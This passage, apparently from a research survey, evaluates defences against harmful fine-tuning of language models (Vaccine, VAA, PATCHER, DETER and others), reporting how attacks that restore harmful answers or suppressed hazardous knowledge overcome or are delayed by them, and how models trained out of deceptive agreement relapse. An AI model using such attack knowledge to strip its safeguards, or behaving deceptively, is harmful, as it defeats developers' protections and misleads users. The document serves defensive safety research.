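Most of the results so far come from the defences' own developers, who chose different attacks and often measured the model only after the attack had ended. Zloczower and colleagues ran the same attack on six defences and tracked harmfulness and capability throughout. They tested Booster, CTRAP and SDD, along with Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning, three anchoring defences that train a model to withstand small disturbances.

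### Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) found that harmful fine-tuning shifts the activations a model produces for its own safety examples, and they suspected that this drift breaks the safety training. Their defence, *Vaccine*, therefore runs each batch of safety examples through the model twice. The first run finds the change in activations, up to a fixed total size, that would most increase the alignment loss. The second run adds that change and trains the model to refuse despite it. This roughly doubles the training time. In tests with 5% harmful data, a moderation model flagged 41.4% of the Vaccine-trained model's answers after 2,000 attack steps and 55.4% after 10,000. With ordinary safety training, the figures were 49.6% and 61.4%. The longer attack also used five times as many examples.

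*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (VAA; Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that fine-tuning makes a model forget some safety examples and not others. It runs a trial attack and labels a safety example "vulnerable" if the model answers it harmfully at any point. It then trains on the vulnerable and the remaining examples as separate groups, drawing more often from whichever group the model currently handles worse. Before each update, it shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases that group's loss, and it gives the loss at the shifted weights more influence as training goes on.

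Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, wanted to stop attackers from restoring hazardous biology knowledge that a developer had suppressed. They combined an unlearning method with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each update at nearby weights where the suppression is weakest. To first order, this means minimising

$$\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\rVert$$

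where $\ell_f$ is low when the model has lost the knowledge and $\rho$, here 0.01, is the distance to the nearby weights. As with Booster, the added term is a distance multiplied by a slope at the current weights. In one test, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the model for three epochs on 20 examples of the suppressed material. Its accuracy on biosecurity questions rose from 26% to 41% with SAM, and from 26% to 63% without it. After a single epoch, it had reached only 30% with SAM. The three-epoch attack presented 60 examples in all, counting repeats, while the attack by Zloczower and colleagues presented 27,000.

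### The attack and the measurements

Zloczower and colleagues applied each of the six defences to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They then used LoRA to fine-tune each defended model for three epochs (3,375 steps) on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of requests and answers. The training data included no ordinary examples to preserve the model's capability. They ran the attack at peak learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $3\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, for a total of 72 runs on defended models. For comparison, they also ran the same attacks on the four original chat models without defences, which added 12 runs.

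Each run saved 21 checkpoints between step 1 and step 3,375. After the first few, the step number grows by a factor of about 1.5 from one checkpoint to the next, so 18 of the 21 fall within the first epoch. The learning rate is zero at step 1, so the first checkpoint is the released model.

At every checkpoint, the model answered 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the training data, and a StrongREJECT judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. Capability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests with 600 questions in total. The tests are MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and ARC-Easy (school science). Guessing would score about 0.25 on three of them and somewhat more on TruthfulQA, where several options can be correct.

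### Every defended model became more harmful

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful after the last step than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, and by between 0.022 and 0.520 in individual runs.

This result is consistent, but it is a weak test of a defence. A well-defended model starts so close to zero that its score has little room to fall. Vaccine on Llama-2, for example, started at 0.013. The smallest rise, 0.022, is equivalent to 22 more fully useful harmful answers per thousand requests. A developer might be very pleased with a defence that allowed no more than that after 3,375 steps.

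A defence fails much more seriously when the model ends up almost as harmful as an undefended one, as happened on Llama-3.1. After three epochs at the highest learning rate, the six defended models had harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model scored 0.528.

Hossain and colleagues found much the same with other attacks. On both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, models defended with Booster or SDD had an average harmfulness across the malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. They also counted only attacks that largely preserved capability, so the result doesn't depend on including models that the attacks had ruined.

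The score of 0.528 probably reflects the training data more than an unfinished attack. Undefended models of similar size reached between 0.86 and 0.90 under the strongest attacks that Hossain and colleagues tried, but models trained on BeaverTails learn to imitate its answers, and the quality of those answers may limit how high they can score. If so, a defended model could take much longer than an undefended one to reach that limit and still end with the same score. The final scores on Llama-3.1 therefore show that the defences did not prevent the attack, but they don't show whether the defences slowed it down.

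### How to read a cost curve

To tell these possibilities apart, we need to know how many fine-tuning steps each model takes to reach each level of harmfulness. Let $h_D(t)$ and $h_U(t)$ be the harmfulness of the defended and undefended models after $t$ steps, and let $c_D(t)$ be the capability of the defended model. Let $t_D(\phi)$ and $t_U(\phi)$ be the number of steps each model takes to first reach harmfulness $\phi$.

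| Measurement | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rise | $h_D(t) - h_D(0)$ | Harmfulness the attack has added since release |
| Gap to the reference | $h_U(t) - h_D(t)$ | Protection the defence still gives |
| Delay | $t_D(\phi)\,/\,t_U(\phi)$ | How many times as much training the attacker needs |
| Capability lost | $c_D(0) - c_D(t)$ | What the attacker gives up |

A defended model can give more harmful answers as training continues even though the gap between it and an undefended model barely changes, as happened in the original tests of VAA. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on film reviews, with 10% harmful data, for up to five epochs, or 625 steps. Between the first epoch and the fifth, the share of harmful answers rose from 14.6% to 20.0% with VAA and from 27.7% to 32.9% without it. These rises of 5.4 and 5.2 points were almost equal, so the gap stayed at about 13 points.

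Harmfulness and capability also have to be measured at the same checkpoint, because an attacker can keep any saved copy of the model. A convenient rule is to discard every checkpoint that exceeds the 10% limit Hossain and colleagues place on capability loss, then take the highest harmfulness among the rest. However, this limit covers only the loss caused by the attack. A defence may already have lowered capability before release, which affects ordinary users even if nobody attacks the model.

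It is tempting to reduce the whole curve to one number. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose the integral

$$\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

where safety is the model's error rate on hazardous biology questions. This gives credit for delay. They point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. They also found that models sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack, which a test of the final model alone would miss.

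However, their score drops whenever capability drops, and a self-destructing model is supposed to lose capability under attack. TAR came last of the eleven models they tested, with 0.145, while an undefended Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.316. TAR had kept safety high but lost most of its capability. Low capability is a serious fault if the released model already has it, as TAR's does, but a success for the defender if it appears only during the attack. The integral does not distinguish these cases, so it is safer to look at the safety and capability curves separately.

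### When the harmfulness rose

In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly delay harmful fine-tuning rather than prevent it. They have good evidence that the defences rarely prevent it, but less evidence of delay. If a defence had delayed the attack for long, harmfulness would have started to rise much later than in the undefended model. They say that some defences delayed the rise, but they don't report how many extra steps the attacker needed.

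The attack's learning-rate schedule may have hidden some of the delay. The learning rate climbs from zero to its peak over the first 337 steps, and 15 of the 21 checkpoints fall within this warm-up. If the climb is linear, total weight movement grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and the first 104 steps can move the weights only about as far as 16 steps at the peak rate. A defence that forced the attacker to move the weights twice as far would then delay the attack by a factor of 1.4, which is less than the spacing between checkpoints. At a constant learning rate, the same defence would double the number of steps. Booster seemed to give a delay of about this size in its developers' tests, so it could be having the same effect here and barely be visible on the curve.

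Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that the early checkpoints don't show the minimum training an attacker would need. An attacker who planned only a few hundred steps would finish the warm-up much sooner, so a defended model that looks safe at step 104 of this attack might be unsafe after 104 steps of a shorter one.

After the warm-up, the learning rate falls towards zero, so the third epoch contributes only about 7% of the sum of all the learning rates, compared with 54% for the first. A curve may therefore be flat during the third epoch because the updates have become tiny. The same imbalance would concentrate the rise in the first epoch even if the defences had no effect on timing.

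Each step of the first epoch also adds eight new examples, so the effect of longer training is mixed with the effect of more data. From step 1,126 onwards, the attack repeats the same 9,000 examples in the same order. Only the last two epochs therefore isolate the effect of training for longer, and most of the rise had usually happened before they began.

### Runs that ended differently

Attack results vary a lot between models and defences, which averages don't show. The following runs, all at the highest learning rate, illustrate this variation.

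| Defence and model | Final harmfulness | Capability at release | Final capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 (peak 0.363) | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made Llama-2 both more harmful and more capable. Huang and colleagues had noticed something similar when they developed Vaccine. As they raised the share of harmful data from 0% to 20%, the defended model's accuracy on film reviews rose from 92.6% to 95.0%. They suggested that Vaccine slightly impairs the model and that harmful fine-tuning repairs this damage while also weakening the safety training. The same explanation may apply to Llama-2 here.

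CTRAP is meant to make an attacked model collapse into repeating "error", but this did not happen with Zephyr. Harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, a score the model could reach only by giving specific and convincing answers. Capability fell by about 13%, so the final checkpoint narrowly fails the 10% rule, although an earlier one might pass. The attacked model still answered about half of the test questions correctly.

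VAA on Qwen3 came closer to self-destruction, although VAA is an anchoring defence and its training does not aim for a collapse. Capability fell to roughly the level of guessing, and harmfulness also fell back from its peak. The final model would be nearly useless, but an attacker would stop near the peak, so the model's capability at that point is what matters. The model lost capability at every learning rate as harmfulness rose, so the attacker did face a trade-off.

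An attacker can try to avoid this trade-off by training on ordinary examples as well. In an earlier version of the paper, *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower and colleagues rewarded the attacked model for keeping its capability and reported that this defeated every defence they evaluated. Because the trade-off curves come from harmful-only training, they may overstate how much capability a careful attacker would lose.

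### VAA on Zephyr

The clearest exception is VAA on Zephyr, where the defence held for the whole attack. These runs count among the 72 in which harmfulness rose, but it never passed 0.069 at any of the three learning rates.

Before any attack, the defended model scored 0.425 on capability, 36% below the undefended Zephyr's 0.664. That score is closer to guessing than to the original, so a developer would struggle to persuade anyone to use the model.

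The low harmfulness might reflect this damage, since a model that can no longer write good answers can't write good harmful ones. But damage does not always protect a model. Hossain and colleagues found that T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine, reduced Llama-3's score on a harder version of MMLU from around 0.4 to below 0.1, yet their attacks still raised its average harmfulness to at least 0.70. VAA may therefore have made Zephyr harder to attack as well as less capable. Checking how well the attacked model answers harmless requests in full sentences would help to settle this, because multiple-choice tests don't measure writing.

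The capability test also has only 600 questions, so its average has a standard error of about 0.02. The difference between 0.425 and 0.664 is far too large to be chance, but the further fall to 0.378 during the attack is less certain. Zloczower and colleagues had used these same questions, together with harmfulness, to choose the settings for VAA, Vaccine, SDD and SAM-unlearning, so the scores at release may be slightly too high. Choosing settings partly for capability still produced a Zephyr model this weak, which suggests that it may be hard for VAA to make that model resistant without also damaging its capability.

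Every run used a single random seed, so a lucky order of training examples could also have helped. The runs at the three learning rates are not independent repetitions, because they all used the same order. When Qi and colleagues repeated an attack on RepNoise with five seeds, at two of the three learning rates the most successful run made the model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Zloczower and colleagues also leave open the possibility that VAA on Zephyr would fail after a fourth or tenth epoch.

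### Which defences the experiment covers

Fan and colleagues designed SAM-unlearning, one of the six defences, to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology. Zloczower and colleagues rewrote it to suppress harmful answers so that they could compare it with the others. The Zephyr model defended with this adapted version was already more harmful at release than the other defended Zephyr models. The adapted version's results don't show how well the original would keep biology knowledge suppressed over 3,375 steps.

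The undefended models are the original chat models, whereas all the defended models have had an extra round of training. Some of the capability lost before release may therefore come from that training and not from the particular defence. The Booster paper avoids this problem by giving its undefended model ordinary safety training on the same refusals.

The experiment leaves out defences that try to remove harmful information from the model's activations, such as RepNoise and KT-IPA. It also leaves out TAR and MLAC, which simulate attacks of many steps. None of the six defences tested prepares the model for more than one attack step, so the 72 runs can't show how much longer protection would last if the defender simulated hundreds of steps.

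## PATCHER: training against hundreds of attack steps at lower cost

TAR needs a new simulated attack for every update, so long simulations take a lot of compute. In June 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University and their colleagues presented PATCHER, which uses each simulated attack for 1,000 updates. This makes it practical to simulate attacks of several hundred steps. The researchers also varied the length of the simulated attack, which gives some direct evidence of how much simulating longer attacks helps.

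### One attack for a thousand updates

PATCHER copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps. It then subtracts the current weights $\theta$ from the attacked weights $\theta_{\text{att}}$ to obtain the attack vector:

$$\delta = \theta_{\text{att}} - \theta$$

The vector contains one number for each weight and records the total change made by the attack, not the path it took. PATCHER keeps this vector fixed for the next 1,000 updates and trains the model to minimise

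$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_s(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_s(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_s$ measures how badly the model predicts safe answers to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to stay safe with the attack vector added to its weights, and the second trains it to be safe without it. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance and is normally 0.5. Higher values gave more resistance to attack, but at $\alpha = 1$ training became unstable and the model could produce incoherent answers.

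After every 1,000 updates, PATCHER attacks the updated model to get a new vector $\delta$. It runs 15 of these rounds. Harmful examples affect the defence only through $\delta$, because the defender's loss has no term for them.

PATCHER combines two of the approaches that Zloczower and colleagues distinguish. It simulates an attack to find a disturbance, then trains the model to withstand that disturbance, much as VAA does with a small shift in the weights. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) applies a similar idea to image models. It adds the displacement from a longer attack without differentiating through all the attack's steps.

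Because PATCHER reuses the vector, it needs only 15 attacks of 300 steps, or 4,500 simulated steps. Running a new 300-step attack before each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million. In the developers' timings, PATCHER took 2.25 hours, compared with 2.50 for TAR, 3.32 for Booster and 1.00 for plain safety training. TAR took longer than PATCHER even though it simulated only 64 steps at a time and updated the released model only 250 times. PATCHER also used less memory, 44 gigabytes to TAR's 71. Running the attacks and the defence on separate processors cut PATCHER's time to 1.55 hours, with somewhat weaker protection in some tests.

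The method works only if resistance to one attack vector carries over to others, since a real attacker will produce a different one. The training curves suggest that it does. Each simulated attack used new random batches of harmful examples, yet attacks in later rounds raised the model's loss on safe answers more slowly. Eventually this loss rose more slowly than in a model with plain safety training.

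### What a longer horizon does to the training signal

The developers also analysed mathematically why a longer simulation should help. Let $z_t(\theta)$ be the weights after $t$ attack steps from $\theta$, let $L_-$ be the attacker's loss and let $L_+$ be the defender's loss. A defender preparing for an attack of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps would ideally use the gradient

$$g = \nabla_\theta L_+\big(z_{T_{\text{test}}}(\theta)\big)$$

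which takes account of how a change in the released weights would alter the whole attack. A defender who simulates $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and uses the same first-order shortcut as TAR computes this instead:

$$\hat g = \nabla L_+\big(z_{T_{\text{train}}}(\theta)\big)$$

The relative gradient error is $\sigma = \lVert \hat g - g \rVert / \lVert g \rVert$, the size of the mistake compared with the size of the correct gradient. Proposition 1 gives an upper limit on it:

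$$\sigma \le \eta\big(M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\eta$ | The attacker's learning rate |
| $T_{\text{test}}$ | The length of the real attack, in steps |
| $T_{\text{train}}$ | The defence horizon, which is at most $T_{\text{test}}$ |
| $M_-$, $M_+$ | Limits on how fast the gradients of $L_-$ and $L_+$ can change as the weights move |
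| $G$ | A limit on the length of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's, between steps $T_{\text{train}}$ and $T_{\text{test}}$ |
| $O(\eta^2)$ | Further terms that become negligible when the learning rate is small enough |

The $M_-$ term comes from the first-order shortcut. The $M_+G$ term comes from stopping the simulation early, and it disappears if the defender simulates the full attack.

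To illustrate the trade-off with invented constants, suppose that $\eta = 0.00001$, $M_- = M_+ = 10$ and $G = 1$. The table gives the bound without its higher-order terms and the full bound from the developers' proof. The full bound is $(1-\eta M_-)^{-T_{\text{test}}}(1-\eta M_+G)^{-(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})} - 1$.

| Attack steps | Defence horizon | Bound without higher-order terms | Full bound |
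|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 4,000 | 300 | 0.77 | 1.16 |

If the relative error is below 1, a small enough update along the estimated gradient is certain to lower the loss that the defender cares about. That guarantee no longer holds above 1, because the estimated gradient may point the wrong way. With these constants, a defender who simulates 300 steps loses the guarantee once the real attack is longer than about 3,600 steps.

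The attacker has an advantage because they choose $T_{\text{test}}$. In this example, each extra attack step raises the simpler bound by 0.0002, while each extra simulated step lowers it by only 0.0001. Even if the defender simulated all 4,000 steps of the longer attack, the bound would be 0.40. That is higher than the 0.37 for a 2,000-step attack with a horizon of 300, because the shortcut's error grows with the length of the attack.

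The proposition bounds the error in the defender's training signal, not the attack success rate. A defender could follow an accurate gradient and still fail to find weights that resist the attack. The defence could also work well despite a high bound, since the true error may be far lower. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the developers used AdamW in their experiments.

Proposition 2 concerns the cost of reusing an old attack vector. After $k$ updates with the same vector from a $T$-step attack,

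$$\sigma \le B_\eta + \eta^2 M_- M_+ T k + O(\eta^3)$$

where $B_\eta$ is the shortcut's error and does not depend on $k$. With the same invented constants, 300 attack steps and 1,000 updates, $B_\eta$ is about 0.03 and reuse adds only 0.003.

Reusing the vector for longer weakened the defence more than one would expect from these numbers. The attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 8.8% when PATCHER replaced the vector every 200 updates, 11.0% when it did so every 500, and 18.2% when it did so every 1,000. The standard version of PATCHER is therefore not the most resistant one. Replacing the vector every 200 updates would take 75 attacks over 15,000 updates, or 22,500 simulated steps, which is still far fewer than 4.5 million.

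### Results on three models

The developers started from pretrained models that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. They trained one copy of each with plain safety training for 15,000 steps and another with PATCHER. Then they fine-tuned every weight of both copies for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 800 school mathematics problems, in batches of four. Qwen3-Max, a large language model, graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives average success rates over five random seeds, in per cent.

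| Model | Safety training | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Plain | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 |
| | PATCHER | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Plain | 56.2 | 39.7 | 67.2 |
| | PATCHER | 33.1 | 20.4 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 90.7 | 48.3 | 91.3 |
| | PATCHER | 56.4 | 26.0 | 55.5 |

PATCHER cuts the attack's success rate by roughly half or more in most of these comparisons, but the reduction on AdvBench shrinks from 68% on the smallest model to 38% on the largest. After the attack, the defended Llama-3-8B still complied with more than half of the AdvBench requests. Three models from different families are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences.

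The attack did not ruin the defended model's general ability. After a similar attack that used everyday instructions instead of the mathematics problems, the smallest model scored 41.9% on MMLU with PATCHER and 35.7% with plain safety training. PATCHER is an anchoring defence, so its developers would want this result, but an attacker who eventually gets past the defence will have a working model.

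The comparison with TAR can't show whether simulating 300 attack steps is better than simulating 64. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, TAR ended at 91.2% on AdvBench, far worse than plain safety training, but it had only 250 updates in which to learn safe behaviour, while the plainly trained model had 15,000. On Llama-3-8B, for which the researchers used the model released by TAR's developers, TAR did better than plain training on two of the three benchmarks.

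### A different judge, a smaller advantage

The size of PATCHER's benefit depends heavily on the judge. The developers had four other language models grade the answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table gives the average success rate over the three benchmarks, in per cent.

| Judge | Plain safety training | PATCHER | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1 | 20.9 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6 | 16.9 | 22 |
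| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4 | 15.7 | 27 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5 | 10.2 | 24 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 26 |

PATCHER does better than plain training under all five judges, but its benefit is three-fifths under Qwen3-Max and about a quarter under the other four. The difference arises mostly because those four rate the plainly trained model's answers as much less harmful than Qwen3-Max does. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, PATCHER's lead is 4.7 points, which is no larger than the standard deviation of its score between seeds.

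A student also labelled 650 answers by hand. Qwen3-Max had counted 139 of them as harmful and the student counted 137, although they often disagreed about which ones. The similar totals suggest that Qwen3-Max's overall strictness was about right. But the developers report agreement for each benchmark, not for each defence, so Qwen3-Max may have been too harsh on the plainly trained model and too lenient on PATCHER. When they counted scores of 4 as well as 5 as harmful, Qwen3-Max's averages were 63.8% for plain training and 36.7% for PATCHER, which is still a clear difference.

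### How far ahead to simulate

In the most useful experiment on attack length, the developers varied the number of attack steps simulated in training and kept the test attack the same. Simulating up to 50 steps gave no robust protection. Resistance improved quickly between 50 and 300 steps, with only small gains after that.

The developers see this as agreeing with Proposition 1, and it does agree on the direction, since a longer horizon helped. But the proposition's main term falls linearly as the horizon grows, so it cannot explain why the gains were large up to 300 steps and small afterwards. They attribute the flattening to differences between the simulated attack's data and the real attack's, which move the two attacks further apart as they get longer.

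The mixture of data in the test attack may be a simpler reason. The simulated attack uses only harmful examples, so 300 steps in batches of four present 1,200 of them, counting repeats. The test attack lasts 2,000 steps, but four-fifths of its examples are mathematics problems, which leaves about 1,600 harmful ones. It therefore has almost seven times as many steps but only a third more harmful examples. By this measure, simulating 400 steps would match the test attack, so there would be little reason to expect large gains from simulating more.

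Another limitation of the experiment is that a longer simulated attack also moves the weights further, so the defender trains against a larger disturbance as well as a later point in the attack. The developers plotted this distance next to the success rate but did not hold it fixed while changing the number of steps. A larger disturbance is not always better. Booster's defence collapsed when its developers enlarged its single step. PATCHER's improvement may come from a disturbance that is both larger and in a more realistic direction.

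Computation is no longer the main obstacle to a longer horizon. Simulating all 2,000 steps in each of the 15 rounds would take 30,000 attack steps, less than twice the 16,000 that TAR used in this comparison. But if the gains do flatten out, longer simulations won't help much.

### When the attacker trains for longer

The developers also varied the number of steps in the real attack while keeping its data fixed. On average across these lengths, PATCHER reduced the attack's success rate by 51% on AdvBench, 41% on BeaverTails and 44% on HEx-PHI compared with plain safety training. They report that the gap stayed consistent as the attack got longer, and conclude that attackers would struggle to break PATCHER just by adding steps on the same data.

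That is better evidence than a single measurement, which Zloczower and colleagues warn against treating as evidence about larger attack budgets. However, the averages are below PATCHER's reductions of 68%, 53% and 55% at the standard 2,000 steps, so its advantage must have been smaller at some other lengths. Both models may also have become more harmful while the gap between them held steady, as happened in VAA's tests.

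PATCHER's standard test also used a fairly light attack. The three-epoch attack by Zloczower and colleagues presented about 17 times as many harmful examples. This comparison gives only a rough idea of scale, because they have not tested PATCHER and their attack used LoRA, whereas the attack on PATCHER changed every weight.

PATCHER's protection was strongest against small fine-tuning sets and declined as the number of examples grew, even where more training steps apparently did not weaken it. Its developers suggest that larger sets make the attack's path noisier and less like the simulated ones. They report a clear benefit when between 5% and 50% of the examples were harmful, but an attacker who holds the weights can train on harmful examples alone.

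PATCHER's advantage was also smaller when the harmful examples came from collections other than BeaverTails, at 37% for one and 20% for another. The developers also found weaker protection under some other training settings. They propose simulating a wider range of attacks, as TAR's developers did.

### Later attempts to make protection last

Casper and colleagues suggested that running tamper-resistance training for longer, or during pretraining, might produce stronger protection. Results published since June 2026 are mixed.

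*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) tested a longer inner loop on a different kind of unwanted behaviour in two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. When the system prompt told these models to please the user, they often agreed with a false belief that they would otherwise have corrected. Training them to answer honestly nearly eliminated this, but ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers brought most of it back. Tang and Khanna therefore added a TAR-style simulated attack. The table gives the percentage of new questions on which the attacked model asserted the false claim.

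| Model | Simulated steps | After 10 attack steps | After 25 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | None | 65.2 | 85.7 |
| QwQ | 16 | 4.0 | 85.7 |
| QwQ | 32 | 2.9 | 84.2 |
| R1 | None | 82.5 | 56.3 |
| R1 | 16 | 10.7 | 24.3 |

The simulation gave strong protection for ten attack steps, but the defence had failed completely by 25 steps on QwQ and had failed by 50 on R1. Doubling the length of the simulated attack to 32 steps made almost no difference on QwQ, where a shorter attack still broke the defence. Spreading the simulated steps over 16 training examples did not help either.

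This is a reason not to treat the defence horizon as a guaranteed minimum. It doesn't directly contradict the PATCHER result, since PATCHER also gave no robust protection with horizons of up to 50 steps, and Tang and Khanna did not test horizons close to 300 steps. They conclude, "Hardening buys robustness to attacks near the ones it simulates". Hardening also made each update take ten times as much computation, and the hardened QwQ followed 71% of harmless system-prompt instructions, compared with 89% for a model trained on the same data without simulated attacks.

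In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved the defence into pretraining and simulated no attack. They trained models of up to one billion parameters from scratch, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. Then, once every 50 training steps, they took a step in the opposite direction on the most medical part of the removed text, which made the model worse at predicting it. To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on all the training text.

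| Parameters (millions) | Tokens needed after filtering alone (millions) | Tokens needed with DETER (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

RMU, an unlearning method applied after pretraining, needed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens as filtering alone at every size. DETER's advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging, although Glarou and Jaggi used a different suppression strength for the largest model and pretrained each model with a single seed. They also extended the attack on the two largest models to about eight times the length the largest had needed to catch up, and the DETER models still predicted medical papers less well than the filtered ones at the end.

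A side experiment by Glarou and Jaggi shows why testing a model before the attack can be misleading. Optimisers keep running records of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate records for ordinary training and for suppression. When they used the same records for both in the smallest model, its loss on medical papers before the attack was 11.0 above the unfiltered model's, instead of 0.5. The suppression looked much stronger, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few attack steps, and the attacker needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning in both cases.

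DETER has no horizon for an attacker to exceed, but it still only delays the attacker. Every model caught up within the attack budget, and the largest DETER model needed only 0.01% as many tokens as its pretraining to do so. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same pattern for unlearning after pretraining, where the knowledge eventually returned with every method tested, but at different speeds.

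## Image protection: a direct comparison of short and long simulated attacks

Experiments on language models have given mixed results on how much a longer simulated attack helps. PATCHER gave robust protection only once the simulation went well beyond 50 steps, while doubling the simulation's length from 16 to 32 steps made almost no difference on QwQ. In October 2026, Kang, Park and Ahn, in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, compared a short and a long simulation on an image model, keeping the rest of the defence the same. The model trained with the long simulation kept most of its protection through 20 epochs of attack, while the one trained with the short simulation lost its protection in the first epoch.

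This experiment concerns image protection rather than language-model safety. The attacker wants to edit other people's pictures, and there are no harmful requests. The experiment is still a fair test of Zloczower and colleagues' argument about short simulations, because the attacker chooses how long to retrain after the provider has released the weights, and the argument doesn't depend on the model producing text.

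### A model that spoils edits of protected pictures

Artists can use tools such as Mist to make tiny changes to a picture's pixels before publishing it. The changes are barely visible, but they disrupt image models used to edit or imitate the picture. Zeng, Cao and Lin (2025), in *GuardDoor*, point out that compressing the picture or adding noise easily cancels such changes. They propose that the companies behind image models train those models to recognise protected pictures and ruin any edit of them.

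Their method relies on the way a typical image-editing model works. An encoder compresses the picture into a smaller array of numbers, a diffusion process changes that array to follow a text prompt, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. Zeng and colleagues retrain the encoder to minimise

$$\lVert D(E(x)) - x\rVert + \alpha\,\lVert E(\tilde{x}) - E(T)\rVert$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $D$ the decoder, $x$ an ordinary picture, $\tilde{x}$ its protected version and $T$ a meaningless target such as a black image. The first term makes sure that ordinary pictures still pass through unharmed. The second makes the encoder treat a protected picture as if it were the target, so the diffusion process starts from the wrong image and the edit comes out useless.

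Kang and colleagues built a similar defence into Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image model, using 3,602 artworks protected with Mist. They gave each protected picture its own high-contrast pattern as a target and retrained part of the decoder as well as the encoder. In their attack, someone who has the model's weights and the protection tool retrains the encoder to treat protected pictures like ordinary ones.

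They assume that the attacker can't obtain the original encoder and decoder, because restoring them would remove the protection without any training. In practice, anyone can download the original Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the experiment represents the case of a provider that has only ever released the protected version of its model.

### Two defences that differ in one step

Both variants start from this protected model and add 20 epochs of look-ahead training, which minimises

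$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}(\psi)$$

Here $\theta$ is the current weights and $\psi$ is the weights after a simulated attack. The first term preserves the model's behaviour before any attack, on both protected and ordinary pictures. The second term is high if the attacked model has stopped producing the patterns, reproduces protected pictures too faithfully, or handles ordinary pictures badly.

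The variants reach $\psi$ in different ways:

$$\psi_{\text{short}} = \text{SimAttack}_K(\theta), \qquad \psi_{\text{long}} = \text{SimAttack}_K(\theta + \Delta)$$

The inner loop has $K = 3$ or $K = 5$ steps in both variants. Once per training epoch, the long variant also attacks a copy of the model for a full pass through the 3,602 pictures and records the attack vector $\Delta$. It adds this vector to the weights before every inner loop, so each loop starts from weights that already include an epoch of attack. PATCHER, the language-model defence from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), reuses a recorded attack vector in much the same way.

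Both variants have inner loops of the same length, so the long one gets no extra loss measurements. Such extra measurements were a weakness of TAR's comparison of different horizons. However, the epoch-long attacks took 6.5 of the 36 hours of look-ahead training on one consumer graphics card, adding about 22% to the training time.

### How long the protection lasted

To measure protection, Kang and colleagues edited the protected and clean versions of each picture with the same prompt and random seed. They compared the results using LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look. A score near zero means that the protection made almost no difference to the edit. They averaged the score over 100 artworks not used in training.

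Even the original Stable Diffusion scores 0.225, because Mist's pixel changes slightly disturb the edit on their own. Kang and colleagues therefore count the provider's protection as removed once the score falls to 0.225 or lower.

| Defence | Score before attack | Score after 20 epochs | Epochs until removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead training | 0.751 | 0.118 | 1 |
| Short simulation | 0.764 | 0.107 | 1 |
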